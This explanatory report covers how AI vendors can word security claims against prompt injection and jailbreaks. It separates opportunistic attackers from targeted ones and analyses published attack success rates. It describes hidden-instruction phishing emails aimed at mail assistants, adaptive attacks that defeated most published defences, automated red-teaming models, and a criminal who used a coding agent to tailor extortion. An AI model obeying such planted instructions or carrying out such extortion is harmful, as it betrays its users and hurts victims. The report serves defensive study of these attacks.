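# What AI security claims guarantee against opportunistic and targeted attackers

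## What a security claim promises, and about which attacker

A security claim is a statement about how well a system will withstand attack. AI developers make these claims about chat assistants, agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail account) and the models underlying both. Customers, auditors and regulators must then decide how much to rely on the claims, which depends largely on how the developer worded them.

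A user asks a hosted assistant, one that runs on its developer's servers, to summarize the morning's email. The assistant can read the user's mail and look things up on the web. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction that the assistant can read but the user cannot see, to forward the last month's internal mail to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an AI system reads that make it act against its user. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also calls this agent hijacking.

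Such mail exists outside the laboratory. In October 2026 the email-security firm Barracuda described phishing messages with one lure for the human reader and another for the assistant that summarises the inbox, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Barracuda also described an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task changing a supplier's payment details. The firm did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was.

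Suppose the vendor of the mail assistant advertises it as "secure against prompt injection". A buyer cannot tell what that means without knowing how many attempts the attacker gets. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported attack success rates in its system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark of 28 scenarios, an attacker found a working injection 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. In a separate coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded on 0.56% of all attempts and broke 13 of the scenarios at least once. The second figure cannot be calculated from the first, because the successes clustered in the weaker scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have been broken.

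How secure a system appears also depends on the attacker's effort. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method university researchers use to harden agents against prompt injections. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had picked those 40 tasks as known weak spots. Even so, a vendor advertising the first figure and a critic citing the second would both be telling the truth.

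A security claim also depends on which consequences it counts. The benchmark behind Anthropic's 2.0% figure tests for irreversible harm, such as stolen data, destroyed data or an unintended payment. An assistant that only tells the user that a fraudulent invoice is urgent has done none of these things, but the user may still pay it.

### The basic terms

A threat model specifies what the defender protects, from whom, what those attackers can do, and what the defender assumes. For the mail assistant, it might cover protecting the contents of the mailbox from outsiders who can email the user but do not have the password, assuming the operator's own staff are honest. Anthropic describes the threat model of its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive because the attacker practises directly on the test scenarios and gets many tries, while real attackers usually have neither advantage. *Threat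 Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) recommends starting from the assets worth attacking, and asks defenders to quantify and justify what they assume about components they did not build and often cannot inspect. If the mail assistant runs on another company's model, that model is one of those components.

A safeguard is any measure that stops, slows, reveals or limits misuse of an AI system, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning an account. For the mail assistant, a typical safeguard is a filter that checks each message before the model acts on it and flags text that looks like a planted instruction.

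A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should have withheld. Someone who gets bomb-making instructions out of a model trained to refuse them has jailbroken it. The attacker is the user, who would usually be the victim in a prompt injection. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most requests in a field of misuse, though each study sets its own threshold for "most".

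Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. An employee who steals a copy can run the model on rented machines, where the owner's filters and account bans no longer apply. A promise to protect only the weights does not cover model stealing, in which an attacker rebuilds a model's function by querying it through its ordinary interface. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for its own engineers, lists this attack.

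The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test requests, on which an attack works, and it means little without the number of tries allowed. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes the share of cases in which an injection succeeds within 15 attacks for many models. This rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

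Figures like these come from red-teaming, which is an authorised attempt to break a system to measure its defences. The most demanding red-teaming uses adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Two published rates can look comparable when they aren't. VentureBeat set OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 beside a figure of 31.5% from Anthropic. OpenAI's figure is a robustness score, where higher is better, against known attacks on one surface. Anthropic's is the share of attempts that succeeded when an attacker adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. A buyer can't use these figures to rank the two products.

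### Four kinds of claim

A vendor can make a definite promise about the mail assistant in four ways. The sentences below and the numbers in them are invented.

| Kind of claim | The sentence for the mail assistant | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | An outsider who uses only published injections, and sends at most 15 messages to a mailbox, will not get the assistant to follow one. | One followed instruction within those limits |
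| Cost | An outsider will need at least 40 hours of skilled work to find a first working injection. | One outsider who finds one in 30 hours |
| Detection | The operator will notice at least 90% of successful injections within an hour. | A staged trial in which the operator notices clearly fewer, or notices them later |
| Containment | Even when the assistant follows a hidden instruction, no mail content leaves the user's account. | Any content that gets out after testers have taken control of the assistant |

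A prevention claim is a promise that a stated attack by a stated attacker will not succeed. A single success disproves the claim, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. What the claim guarantees therefore depends on its limits. The claim in the table covers only fifteen messages and known techniques, so it remains true if the sixteenth message or a new technique works, even though the user loses the mail. A vendor can narrow the limits until the claim covers no real attacker, or omit them and in effect promise prevention against everybody. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls the demand for protection against all attacks the traditional threat model, and considers it appropriate in high-assurance settings but not for the mass of profit-seeking crime on the internet.

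Press coverage often omits the limits of a security claim, even when the developer stated them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser environments, at ten attempts each, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. With those safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 11 of the environments in one configuration of the model and 15 in the other. The result with safeguards on is good evidence for a prevention claim about those attacks, that number of attempts and that configuration, but weak evidence that the problem is solved. When Anthropic published results for an earlier browser agent, it wrote that a success rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

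A cost claim is a promise that a successful attack will take at least a stated amount of money, time, skill or computing. Some attackers may still get in. A single success that took less than the stated amount refutes the claim, provided the testers accurately recorded what they used, including on failed attempts. The claim must also specify whether the amount applies to the first success or to every one, since an attacker who has spent 40 hours on an injection may be able to reuse it on the next mailbox with almost no extra work. Vendors often write that a measure "raises the bar" or "makes attacks harder", but no observation could contradict these claims if they don't state an amount.

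A vendor that makes a detection claim promises that somebody will notice an attack, with a stated probability and within a stated time. Refuting a claim of 90% detection takes a measured rate, not a single missed attack, and measuring the rate requires a count of all attacks, including the ones nobody noticed. Incident records leave those out, so the operator has to stage its own attacks. If it stages 100 and catches 70, the claim is false for any practical purpose. The claim must also specify when the stated time begins, because a malicious message can sit in a mailbox for a week before the assistant reads it.

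A containment claim is a promise about what an attacker still cannot reach after an attack has succeeded. To test it, testers make the assistant obey them and then try to reach what the claim says they can't, so the result doesn't depend on how easily the model can be fooled. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains this kind of reasoning behind Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that, among other things, limits browsing to stored copies of pages. The claim in the table covers only mail leaving the account, so an assistant obeying an attacker could still delete the mail or lie about it.

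An attack success rate such as "2.0% within 15 attempts" is a measurement and doesn't by itself belong to any of the four kinds. Somebody still has to decide what to promise based on it. The idea of standardising such promises is older than AI agents. MITRE (2013), a non-profit that does research for the US government, published a vocabulary for stating claims about how a defender's decisions affect an adversary's behaviour. It wanted people to be able to compare claims across environments and to see from a claim what evidence to look for.

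### Opportunistic and targeted attackers

An opportunistic attacker takes any victim or system that yields and moves on when one resists, like someone who plants an injection on a public web page and waits for any assistant to read it. A targeted attacker wants a particular victim, system or capability, such as access to one finance director's mailbox, and keeps trying. The economics also differ, because *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that an attack that costs about the same for one victim as for a million does not have to pay off on each. In *Types of Attack* (2012), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin treats skill as separate from targeting. A highly skilled worm writer may not care whom the worm infects, while a targeted attack may use nothing new except what the attacker has learned about the victim. Bellovin therefore advises asking "who would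 be likely to target you, and how good are they?" Prevention claims are hardest to support against a resourced targeted attacker, who combines targeting with plenty of money, skill and time. A vendor can often promise to stop opportunists, but its promises about resourced targeted attackers usually have to be about cost, detection or containment.

### What "taxation" means

Security writers sometimes describe raising an attacker's costs as taxation, or cost imposition. Like a tax, such a defence makes an activity more expensive without preventing it, and those with the least to gain give it up first. A defence can also make a system less useful to legitimate users. In one of the PIPETTE tests, a rival filter, PromptGuard, blocked slightly more attacks but did so by discarding whole emails and documents, and the agent using it completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, according to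 Help Net Security.

The "jailbreak tax" is the loss in answer quality when a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals. To measure it, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, needed answers that were easier to grade than a bomb recipe. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics for example, and then applied eight published jailbreaks. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. That is the largest drop, so other jailbreaks may lose much less. The loss falls on the attacker, but defenders don't control its size. It hardly applies to the mail assistant, because a thief can use a forwarded mailbox even if the assistant forwards it clumsily.

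In military strategy and cyber policy, cost imposition has a wider meaning that can include retaliation. *Imposing Costs On Cyber Attackers* proposes ending "free" attacks, in which the attacker faces no penalty for trying. Such a penalty works by making attackers fear the consequences, and it requires the defender to identify them. A cost claim about an AI system concerns the effort an attacker must spend before succeeding, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone identifies the attacker.

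Anyone writing or judging a security promise about a system like the mail assistant should first sort its attackers by what they want and the resources each attempt takes, then check whether any of them can be prevented from succeeding. Makers of safes, smart cards, industrial plants and ciphers have developed ways to state protection that are worth borrowing, and AI developers and regulators have already named the attackers they plan for. The next step is to measure the resources a successful attack takes and judge whether they are enough to matter to the attacker in question. If they aren't, the promise has to rest on what the operator will detect and how soon, and on what the attacker still can't reach after succeeding. These steps have to come before writing the full statement, arranging to keep it true as the system and its attackers change, and judging how much such a statement can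 promise.

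## Sort the attackers by what they want and what each attempt costs them

Security textbooks often start with one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who has a list of attacks to try. Alice is safe if she blocks every attack on the list. If Mallory keeps going until he succeeds or runs out of attacks, she has to block them all to be safe, because he will eventually try one she left open. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, accepts this reasoning for a single determined attacker but not for the internet as a whole.

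About two billion people were online when Herley wrote. The textbook reasoning would hold for all of them only if each had a persistent attacker, and there are far fewer attackers than that. Even if there were two million, about a third of the number of software developers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. Blocking every attack would still be sufficient to protect any one user, but it is necessary only for the few whom a persistent attacker has singled out.

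If every defence were necessary for everyone, leaving one out would be as bad as having none, and nobody could rank one defence above another. It would also be hard to explain why most people ignore most security advice and rarely suffer for it.

These numbers are less reassuring for a company that runs an AI system than for its users. One person's mailbox may never attract an attacker, but the operator of a mail assistant with millions of users has to defend against everyone who targets any of them. Only a few companies hold the weights of a leading model, so a shortage of attackers is unlikely to protect them.

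### When an attack pays

Herley then looks only at attackers who want money. For them an attack makes sense when

E[G] − C > 0

where E[G] is the average gain from an attack and C is its average cost. The average has to include the attacks that fail. The cost has to include finding the victim beforehand and turning the access into money afterwards. If the gain were infinite or the cost zero, the condition would rule nothing out, and Alice would be back to blocking everything. Herley doubts that crime for profit ever gets there. If an attack were truly free, criminals would run it against everyone all the time, and people would wonder why there was so little spam.

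A partial defence can be enough to deter a criminal who wants money. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt on a mail assistant costs the criminal $2 and one attempt in 100 works. To make a profit, the criminal needs to earn more than $200 per success. A new filter that stops half of the attempts that used to work raises that figure to $400. The criminal may then do better elsewhere, even though one attempt in 200 still works.

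How the cost grows with the number of victims matters as much as its size. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost:

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

Here C(N) is the cost of attacking N people. Spam, self-spreading worms and injection text on a public web page are scalable. For a non-scalable attack, C(N) rises in proportion to N. Any attack that takes human work on each victim, such as finding out where someone went to school to answer a security question, is non-scalable.

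Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reports a 2010 talk in which Herley said that with a scalable attack, "you attack everyone as often as possible." Defenders and rival criminals notice anything sent to millions of people, which is a weakness of such attacks. But the attacks reach everybody, so in Herley's view everybody needs a defence against them. If defenders have to neglect something, it should be among the non-scalable attacks.

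### Finding a victim worth the trouble

A criminal who attacks victims one at a time has to choose them without knowing who will fall for the attack and be worth robbing. Herley treats this choice as a classification problem, much like a medical test. Let d be the share of targets that are viable, meaning the attack would work on them and make money. Let T be the share of attacks that must make money for the criminal to profit overall. The criminal looks for some visible sign of a viable target, such as a job title or a postcode.

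By Bayes' theorem, when viable targets are rare, the chance that a target showing the sign is viable is roughly d times the ratio of the sign's frequency among viable targets to its frequency among the rest. That chance has to reach T, so the ratio has to reach T/d. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable (d) and 1 attack in 20 must pay (T), the sign must be at least 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

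In a population of a million, those numbers give 100 viable targets. Suppose all 100 show the sign, and so does one in 500 of the others, or about 2,000 people. The criminal attacks about 2,100 people and profits from 100 of them, or one in 21, which is close to breaking even. If one in 50 of the others showed the sign, the money from the same 100 successes would have to cover about 20,000 failed attacks.

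A ratio of 500 is very hard to reach. Herley compares it with mammograms. After decades of work and millions of examples, they flag women with cancer about 14.5 times as often as women without it. The criminal can be choosier and attack only people with the strongest signs, but will then miss most of the viable targets. In one of Herley's illustrations, where 1 target in 100,000 is viable and 1 attack in 10 must make money, the criminal can profitably pick out less than 1% of the viable targets.

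According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who spends effort on each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few people, as wealth and fame are. Fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. A finance director whose name and title appear on the company's website meets both conditions. Defenders can see these signs too, and *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* concludes that people in such a niche should invest in extra defence and the rest of the population need not. The vendor of a mail assistant could check its customer list for the same signs before deciding what to promise each customer.

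Even a successful break-in may earn little. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on by an irreversible method. Each mule can handle one or two transfers. Herley therefore thinks the supply of mules limits this kind of theft, rather than the supply of stolen passwords.

### What a modest defence does

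An attacker who knows the name of a bank customer's dog may be able to get into the customer's account. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) uses this example to explain why bad security habits harm so few people. Learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth, so a mass attacker has to overcome the combined effort of all the users. An attacker who wants one particular account needs only one dog's name, and will look for whatever that victim has protected least.

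Google (2019) and two American universities measured this difference on real accounts. Bitdefender, a security company, reported that the study covered more than 350,000 hijacking attempts and also quoted its results for stronger measures. The figures below are the shares of attacks that each measure helped to block.

| Measure on the account | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
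| Recovery phone number | up to 100% | 99% | 66% |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's own device | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Adding a phone number to an account takes a minute and stops nearly all mass attacks, but it fails against about a third of targeted attacks. The risk to a targeted victim may be higher than that, because the percentages count attacks, not attackers. A bot that fails moves on to the next account, while someone who wants a particular account can try again with a different method.

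AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a mass attacker who did move on when blocked. A Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably after money, broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about six weeks. The attacker had modest skills and relied on commercial AI services for tools and plans. They got in through exposed login pages and weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. Attempts against patched software or closed ports mostly failed, and the attacker then looked for easier targets.

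Ordinary precautions were enough to deter this attacker. It is unclear how typical the case is, since AWS could study it in such detail only because the attacker had left plans and victims' data on an open server. Careful attackers are harder to study and may also be harder to deter.

### When language models do the tailoring

The attacker in the AWS case used AI mainly to reach more victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect a bigger change, in which language models let criminals tailor an attack to each of a very large number of victims. Until now, they argue, an attacker could target many people or tailor an attack to a few, but almost never both, so ordinary people have seldom had to worry about a skilled attacker studying them individually.

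Their model is close to Herley's:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit

The model explains why criminals prefer popular software. An exploit, a working way of using a weakness, probably costs less to develop for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. A language model could change this by lowering the cost of finding weaknesses in obscure programs. It could also raise the profit from each victim by working out what that person would pay most to protect. It need not be very reliable. If 10% of the attempts fail because the language model reported a weakness that doesn't exist, the criminal loses about 10% of the value.

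To test the first possibility, Carlini and colleagues gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 of those by hand, three of them severe. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the researchers' work. Companies with millions of users paid an average of $501 per report of a similar flaw. The researchers concluded that a criminal probably couldn't profit from extensions with so few users.

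They tested the second possibility on the published email archive of Enron, a collapsed energy company, which holds half a million messages from 150 employees. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100. A more capable model read each employee's mail as a whole and correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, the kind of secret a blackmailer looks for. Running that model over the entire archive would have cost several thousand dollars. In another test, a model searched a million images from the web for roughly $10,000, about a cent each, and the researchers ended up with 12 that contained sensitive financial information.

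The researchers therefore judged that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected this to change, because the price of a given level of model performance had been falling steeply while the price of human labour had not. They had also tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

Herley's condition shows how much a fall in cost could matter. A tailored attack by a language model is still non-scalable under his definition, since attacking a thousand victims costs about a thousand times as much as attacking one, but each attack may now cost very little. In his example, an attempt cost a twentieth of what a success brought in, so 1 attempt in 20 had to succeed for the criminal to break even. If an attempt cost a hundredth as much, only 1 in 2,000 would have to succeed, and the sign of a good target would have to be only 5 times as common among good targets as among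 others, instead of 500 times. If an attempt cost a five-hundredth of the original amount, the criminal would not need to choose targets at all. This calculation changes only the cost, so it assumes that the cheap attack works as often as the expensive one.

For phishing, there is some evidence that it does. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on a link in personalised emails that a model had researched and written without help. Emails by human experts did equally well, while 12% of recipients clicked in ordinary phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating one such email from a person's public social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004. These figures cover only clicks and writing, and a criminal still has to deliver the messages and recruit money mules to get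 the money out.

However, attackers can collect money more easily now than when Herley wrote. He listed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as one of several possible strategies, and cited an estimate that spammers worldwide earned tens of millions of dollars a year in total. Carlini and colleagues say Bitcoin later changed the economics of malware by making illicit payments easier. According to *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the average ransomware payout had passed $2 million by 2025.

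Three months after Carlini and colleagues published their estimate, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a criminal who was already attacking many victims and tailoring the extortion to each. Using Anthropic's coding agent, this person may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and government bodies. The criminal chose victims opportunistically, largely by scanning the internet for vulnerable systems. After a break-in, the agent read the stolen financial records, worked out how much to demand and wrote a ransom note for that victim. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000.

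Ransom demands don't show what victims paid, so the case doesn't prove that the method was profitable. But a criminal who hopes for six figures from each victim can easily afford a few thousand dollars of computing, while one looking for individual passwords cannot. That would explain why tailored extortion reached organisations while the attacks on private individuals in the Enron test still looked too expensive. *Ransomware 3.0* argues that smaller victims will follow. Its laboratory prototype carried out a complete attack for about $0.70 in model fees. At that price, victims too small to interest today's gangs might become worth attacking, though the fee excludes the other costs in Herley's C, such as collecting the ransom.

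### Two questions to ask about each attacker

A message that mentioned the victim's colleagues and current projects used to be fair evidence that its sender wanted that particular victim, because few people had the means to write thousands of them. That inference is no longer safe. It is better to ask whether the attacker would go elsewhere if this target resisted, and to ask separately how much money, skill and time the attacker has. Bellovin likewise advises keeping skill separate from targeting.

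| Attacker | Insists on this target? | Resources | What is likely to end the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who plants injection text on public web pages for any assistant to read | No | Small | Too few assistants obey the text |
| A crime group that has a model write a message for one executive's assistant, and others for thousands more | No | Large | Other victims pay better |
| A lone person who wants a chat assistant's help with a weapon | Yes, on getting the help | Small | The person runs out of ideas, time or accounts |
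| A state that wants one developer's model weights | Yes | Large | The state changes its priorities |

Developers and regulators often use longer, numbered scales of attackers, but many mistakes come from treating these two questions as one. A vendor might wrongly assume that no defence will discourage the crime group because it has skilled people and plenty of money. The group behaves like Herley's mass attacker, and it is also the attacker Carlini and colleagues had in mind, a capable group that wants as much profit as possible and doesn't care whose money it is. A filter that makes this vendor's assistant less profitable to exploit than a competitor's may be enough, for as long as the competitor's stays easier to exploit.

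The message to the executive could also come from a rival company that is in the middle of a takeover bid and needs that particular mailbox. The first message might look the same from either attacker. The target could tell them apart only after it failed, when the crime group would move on and the rival would try again. A vendor that wants to cover both has to promise protection against the rival's repeated attempts.

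The likely mistake with the lone person is the opposite one, assuming that someone with few resources will soon give up. This person isn't seeking profit, so they won't stop because an attempt has become unprofitable. They are limited by their free time and skill. They insist on getting the help but not on a particular product, so they may turn to a weaker model that refuses less. This matters later in judging whether an attack requires enough time and skill.

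*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* confines its argument to attackers who want money, and leaves open which targets are most at risk from attackers with other motives. Carlini and colleagues also exclude states, arguing that states already have all the resources they need. A state that wants model weights for strategic reasons doesn't have to sell them or find a money mule. It still has limits, but it may value the weights so highly that hardly any attack is too expensive. This is close to the extreme case where Herley's condition rules out no attacks and Alice must again block every attack on the list. She would also need to know that the list was complete, but Herley notes that new attacks keep appearing and that some are probably unknown to any defender.

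## Check whether prevention can be claimed at all

An attacker who insists on one target will usually get more than one try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts gets in 63% of the time, and one with 500 gets in 99% of the time. To keep the risk below 1% over 500 attempts, a vendor would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

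An opportunistic attacker spreads attempts over many victims. Anthropic measured a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt on Claude Opus 5. At that rate, sending one message to each of a million mailboxes would succeed about 2,000 times on average. Each user's risk is small, but the operator can expect somebody to lose mail. The actual number of successes could be far from the average because the same assistant processes every message, so one wording might work on most of the mailboxes or on hardly any.

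### Real attempts are not independent

The formula usually overstates the danger when successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, as they did in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5. In a hypothetical test of 100 scenarios, 90 can't be broken and each attempt on the other 10 has a 10% chance of success, so the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken all 10 weak ones, or 10% of the total, while the formula gives 63%.

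An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than independent tries would predict. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco tested 15 models with single hostile prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adjust, averaging just under five attacker messages. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded with 2.7% of single prompts and in 24.7% of conversations, while five independent tries would have succeeded about 13% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%, close to what five independent tries would give. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% with single prompts to 30.9% in conversations. The comparison is rough because the single prompts and the conversations were different attacks.

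Anthropic's published results for prompt injection are mostly below the values the formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that uses very strong attacks. The Opus 4.6 figures come from the February 2026 system card, as quoted by VentureBeat, and cover an agent that operates a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no added safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from the later 28-scenario benchmark, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column applies the formula to the one-attempt rate.

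| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The gap is small at 10 or 15 attempts and wide at 100, as one would expect if the attacker quickly breaks the weak scenarios and then keeps failing on the strong ones. That is somewhat reassuring for a vendor, but 63% is still far from prevention. The rows don't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 because the tests differ. Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were tested on the same benchmark. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, and 20.0% of the time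 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test design can matter more than the model. In Gray Swan's public competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts, compared with the 4.7% in the table. When Anthropic tested the same model in a browser, with 100 attempts per environment and its newer safeguards on, the rate was 1.4%. That is the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts. An attacker could often break Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment.

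A vendor promising prevention should quote a rate measured on the product it sells, at the number of attempts the promise covers. If the promise covers 500 messages and the test stopped at 15, the vendor has to extend the test to 500 or limit the promise to 15.

### What a clean test proves

Some tests end without a single success. If the true success rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how high p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a clean result. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly

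p = 3/n

If 1,000 attack attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. An attacker who made 500 independent attempts at a 0.3% success rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A vendor would need about 4,500 tests without a successful attack to support a promise that fewer than 1% of attackers succeed within 15 messages, and about 150,000 to support the same promise over 500 messages.

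Those tests also have to be independent. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 found no successful attacks across 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the attack success rate would be 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment probably tend to fail together. At worst, the ten attempts in each environment count as only one, which raises the limit to 2.3%.

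The bigger limitation is that the 0.3% applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, combined more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and added 500 guided by experts. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the four models tested, with a first one costing under $300, and none for the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none is good evidence that someone who mixes published techniques at random will rarely break those two models. The test doesn't measure how often an attacker with a new technique would succeed, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor.

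Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 injection attempts. By the rule above, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 0.05%. Willison still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might get through, and more attempts of the same kind would not rule that out.

### Attackers who know the defence

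In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had typically used a fixed list of attacks or automated attacks not designed for the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

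Two of the defences mark or repeat the user's instructions to stop the model from following instructions planted in a document. A standard set of attacks had a success rate as low as 1% against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, attacks succeeded on every request in the test.

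Separate detectors, which inspect text and flag suspicious passages, did little better. The attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the best one, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The three included PromptGuard, the filter that discarded whole emails in the PIPETTE comparison.

The automated attack on the detectors could see each detector's confidence score, which an outsider sending mail normally can't. But keeping a defence secret protected it less than its designers hoped. An attack with no knowledge of MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden test, still succeeded 76% of the time, and an attack with full knowledge of it succeeded 95% of the time. In a competition with over 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario tested, even with limited information and feedback. On a subset where the researchers ran both human and automated attacks, the automated search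 succeeded 69% of the time.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence was tested on the benchmark from its original evaluation. They also don't show how hard each defence is to break, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether it could be broken at all. The results therefore refute claims that these defences prevent attacks by a well-resourced attacker, but leave open whether the same defences make attacks harder. The researchers still thought detectors were useful for blocking "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks".

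Nasr and colleagues thought training was more promising when the attacker keeps improving while the defender trains. OpenAI has since done this on a large scale with GPT-Red, an internal model it trains to find prompt injections. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded on only a small share of them. GPT-Red's direct injections work 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

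That is a large improvement against GPT-Red, but it doesn't automatically carry over to other attackers. At 0.05% per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed less than 1% of the time, yet attacks on the same model succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts on the benchmark in Anthropic's system card. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, since the benchmark hides its injections in material the agent reads, and Anthropic was reporting on a competitor's model. Still, a buyer who had read only the first figure would have badly underestimated the second. Nasr and colleagues had described the same limit for such training in image recognition, where it gave meaningful robustness against the kind of attack used in the training.

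For now, an attacker would need a lot of money to copy GPT-Red, because OpenAI trained it with as much compute as it used for some of its largest post-training runs. But GPT-Red weakens the assumption that only talented people can tailor an attack to a defence.

### Why layers fail together

Vendors often respond to these results by adding layers. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss as few as 1 in 10,000 (1% of 1%) only if the attacks that fool the first filter are no more likely than others to fool the second.

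For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, facing the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

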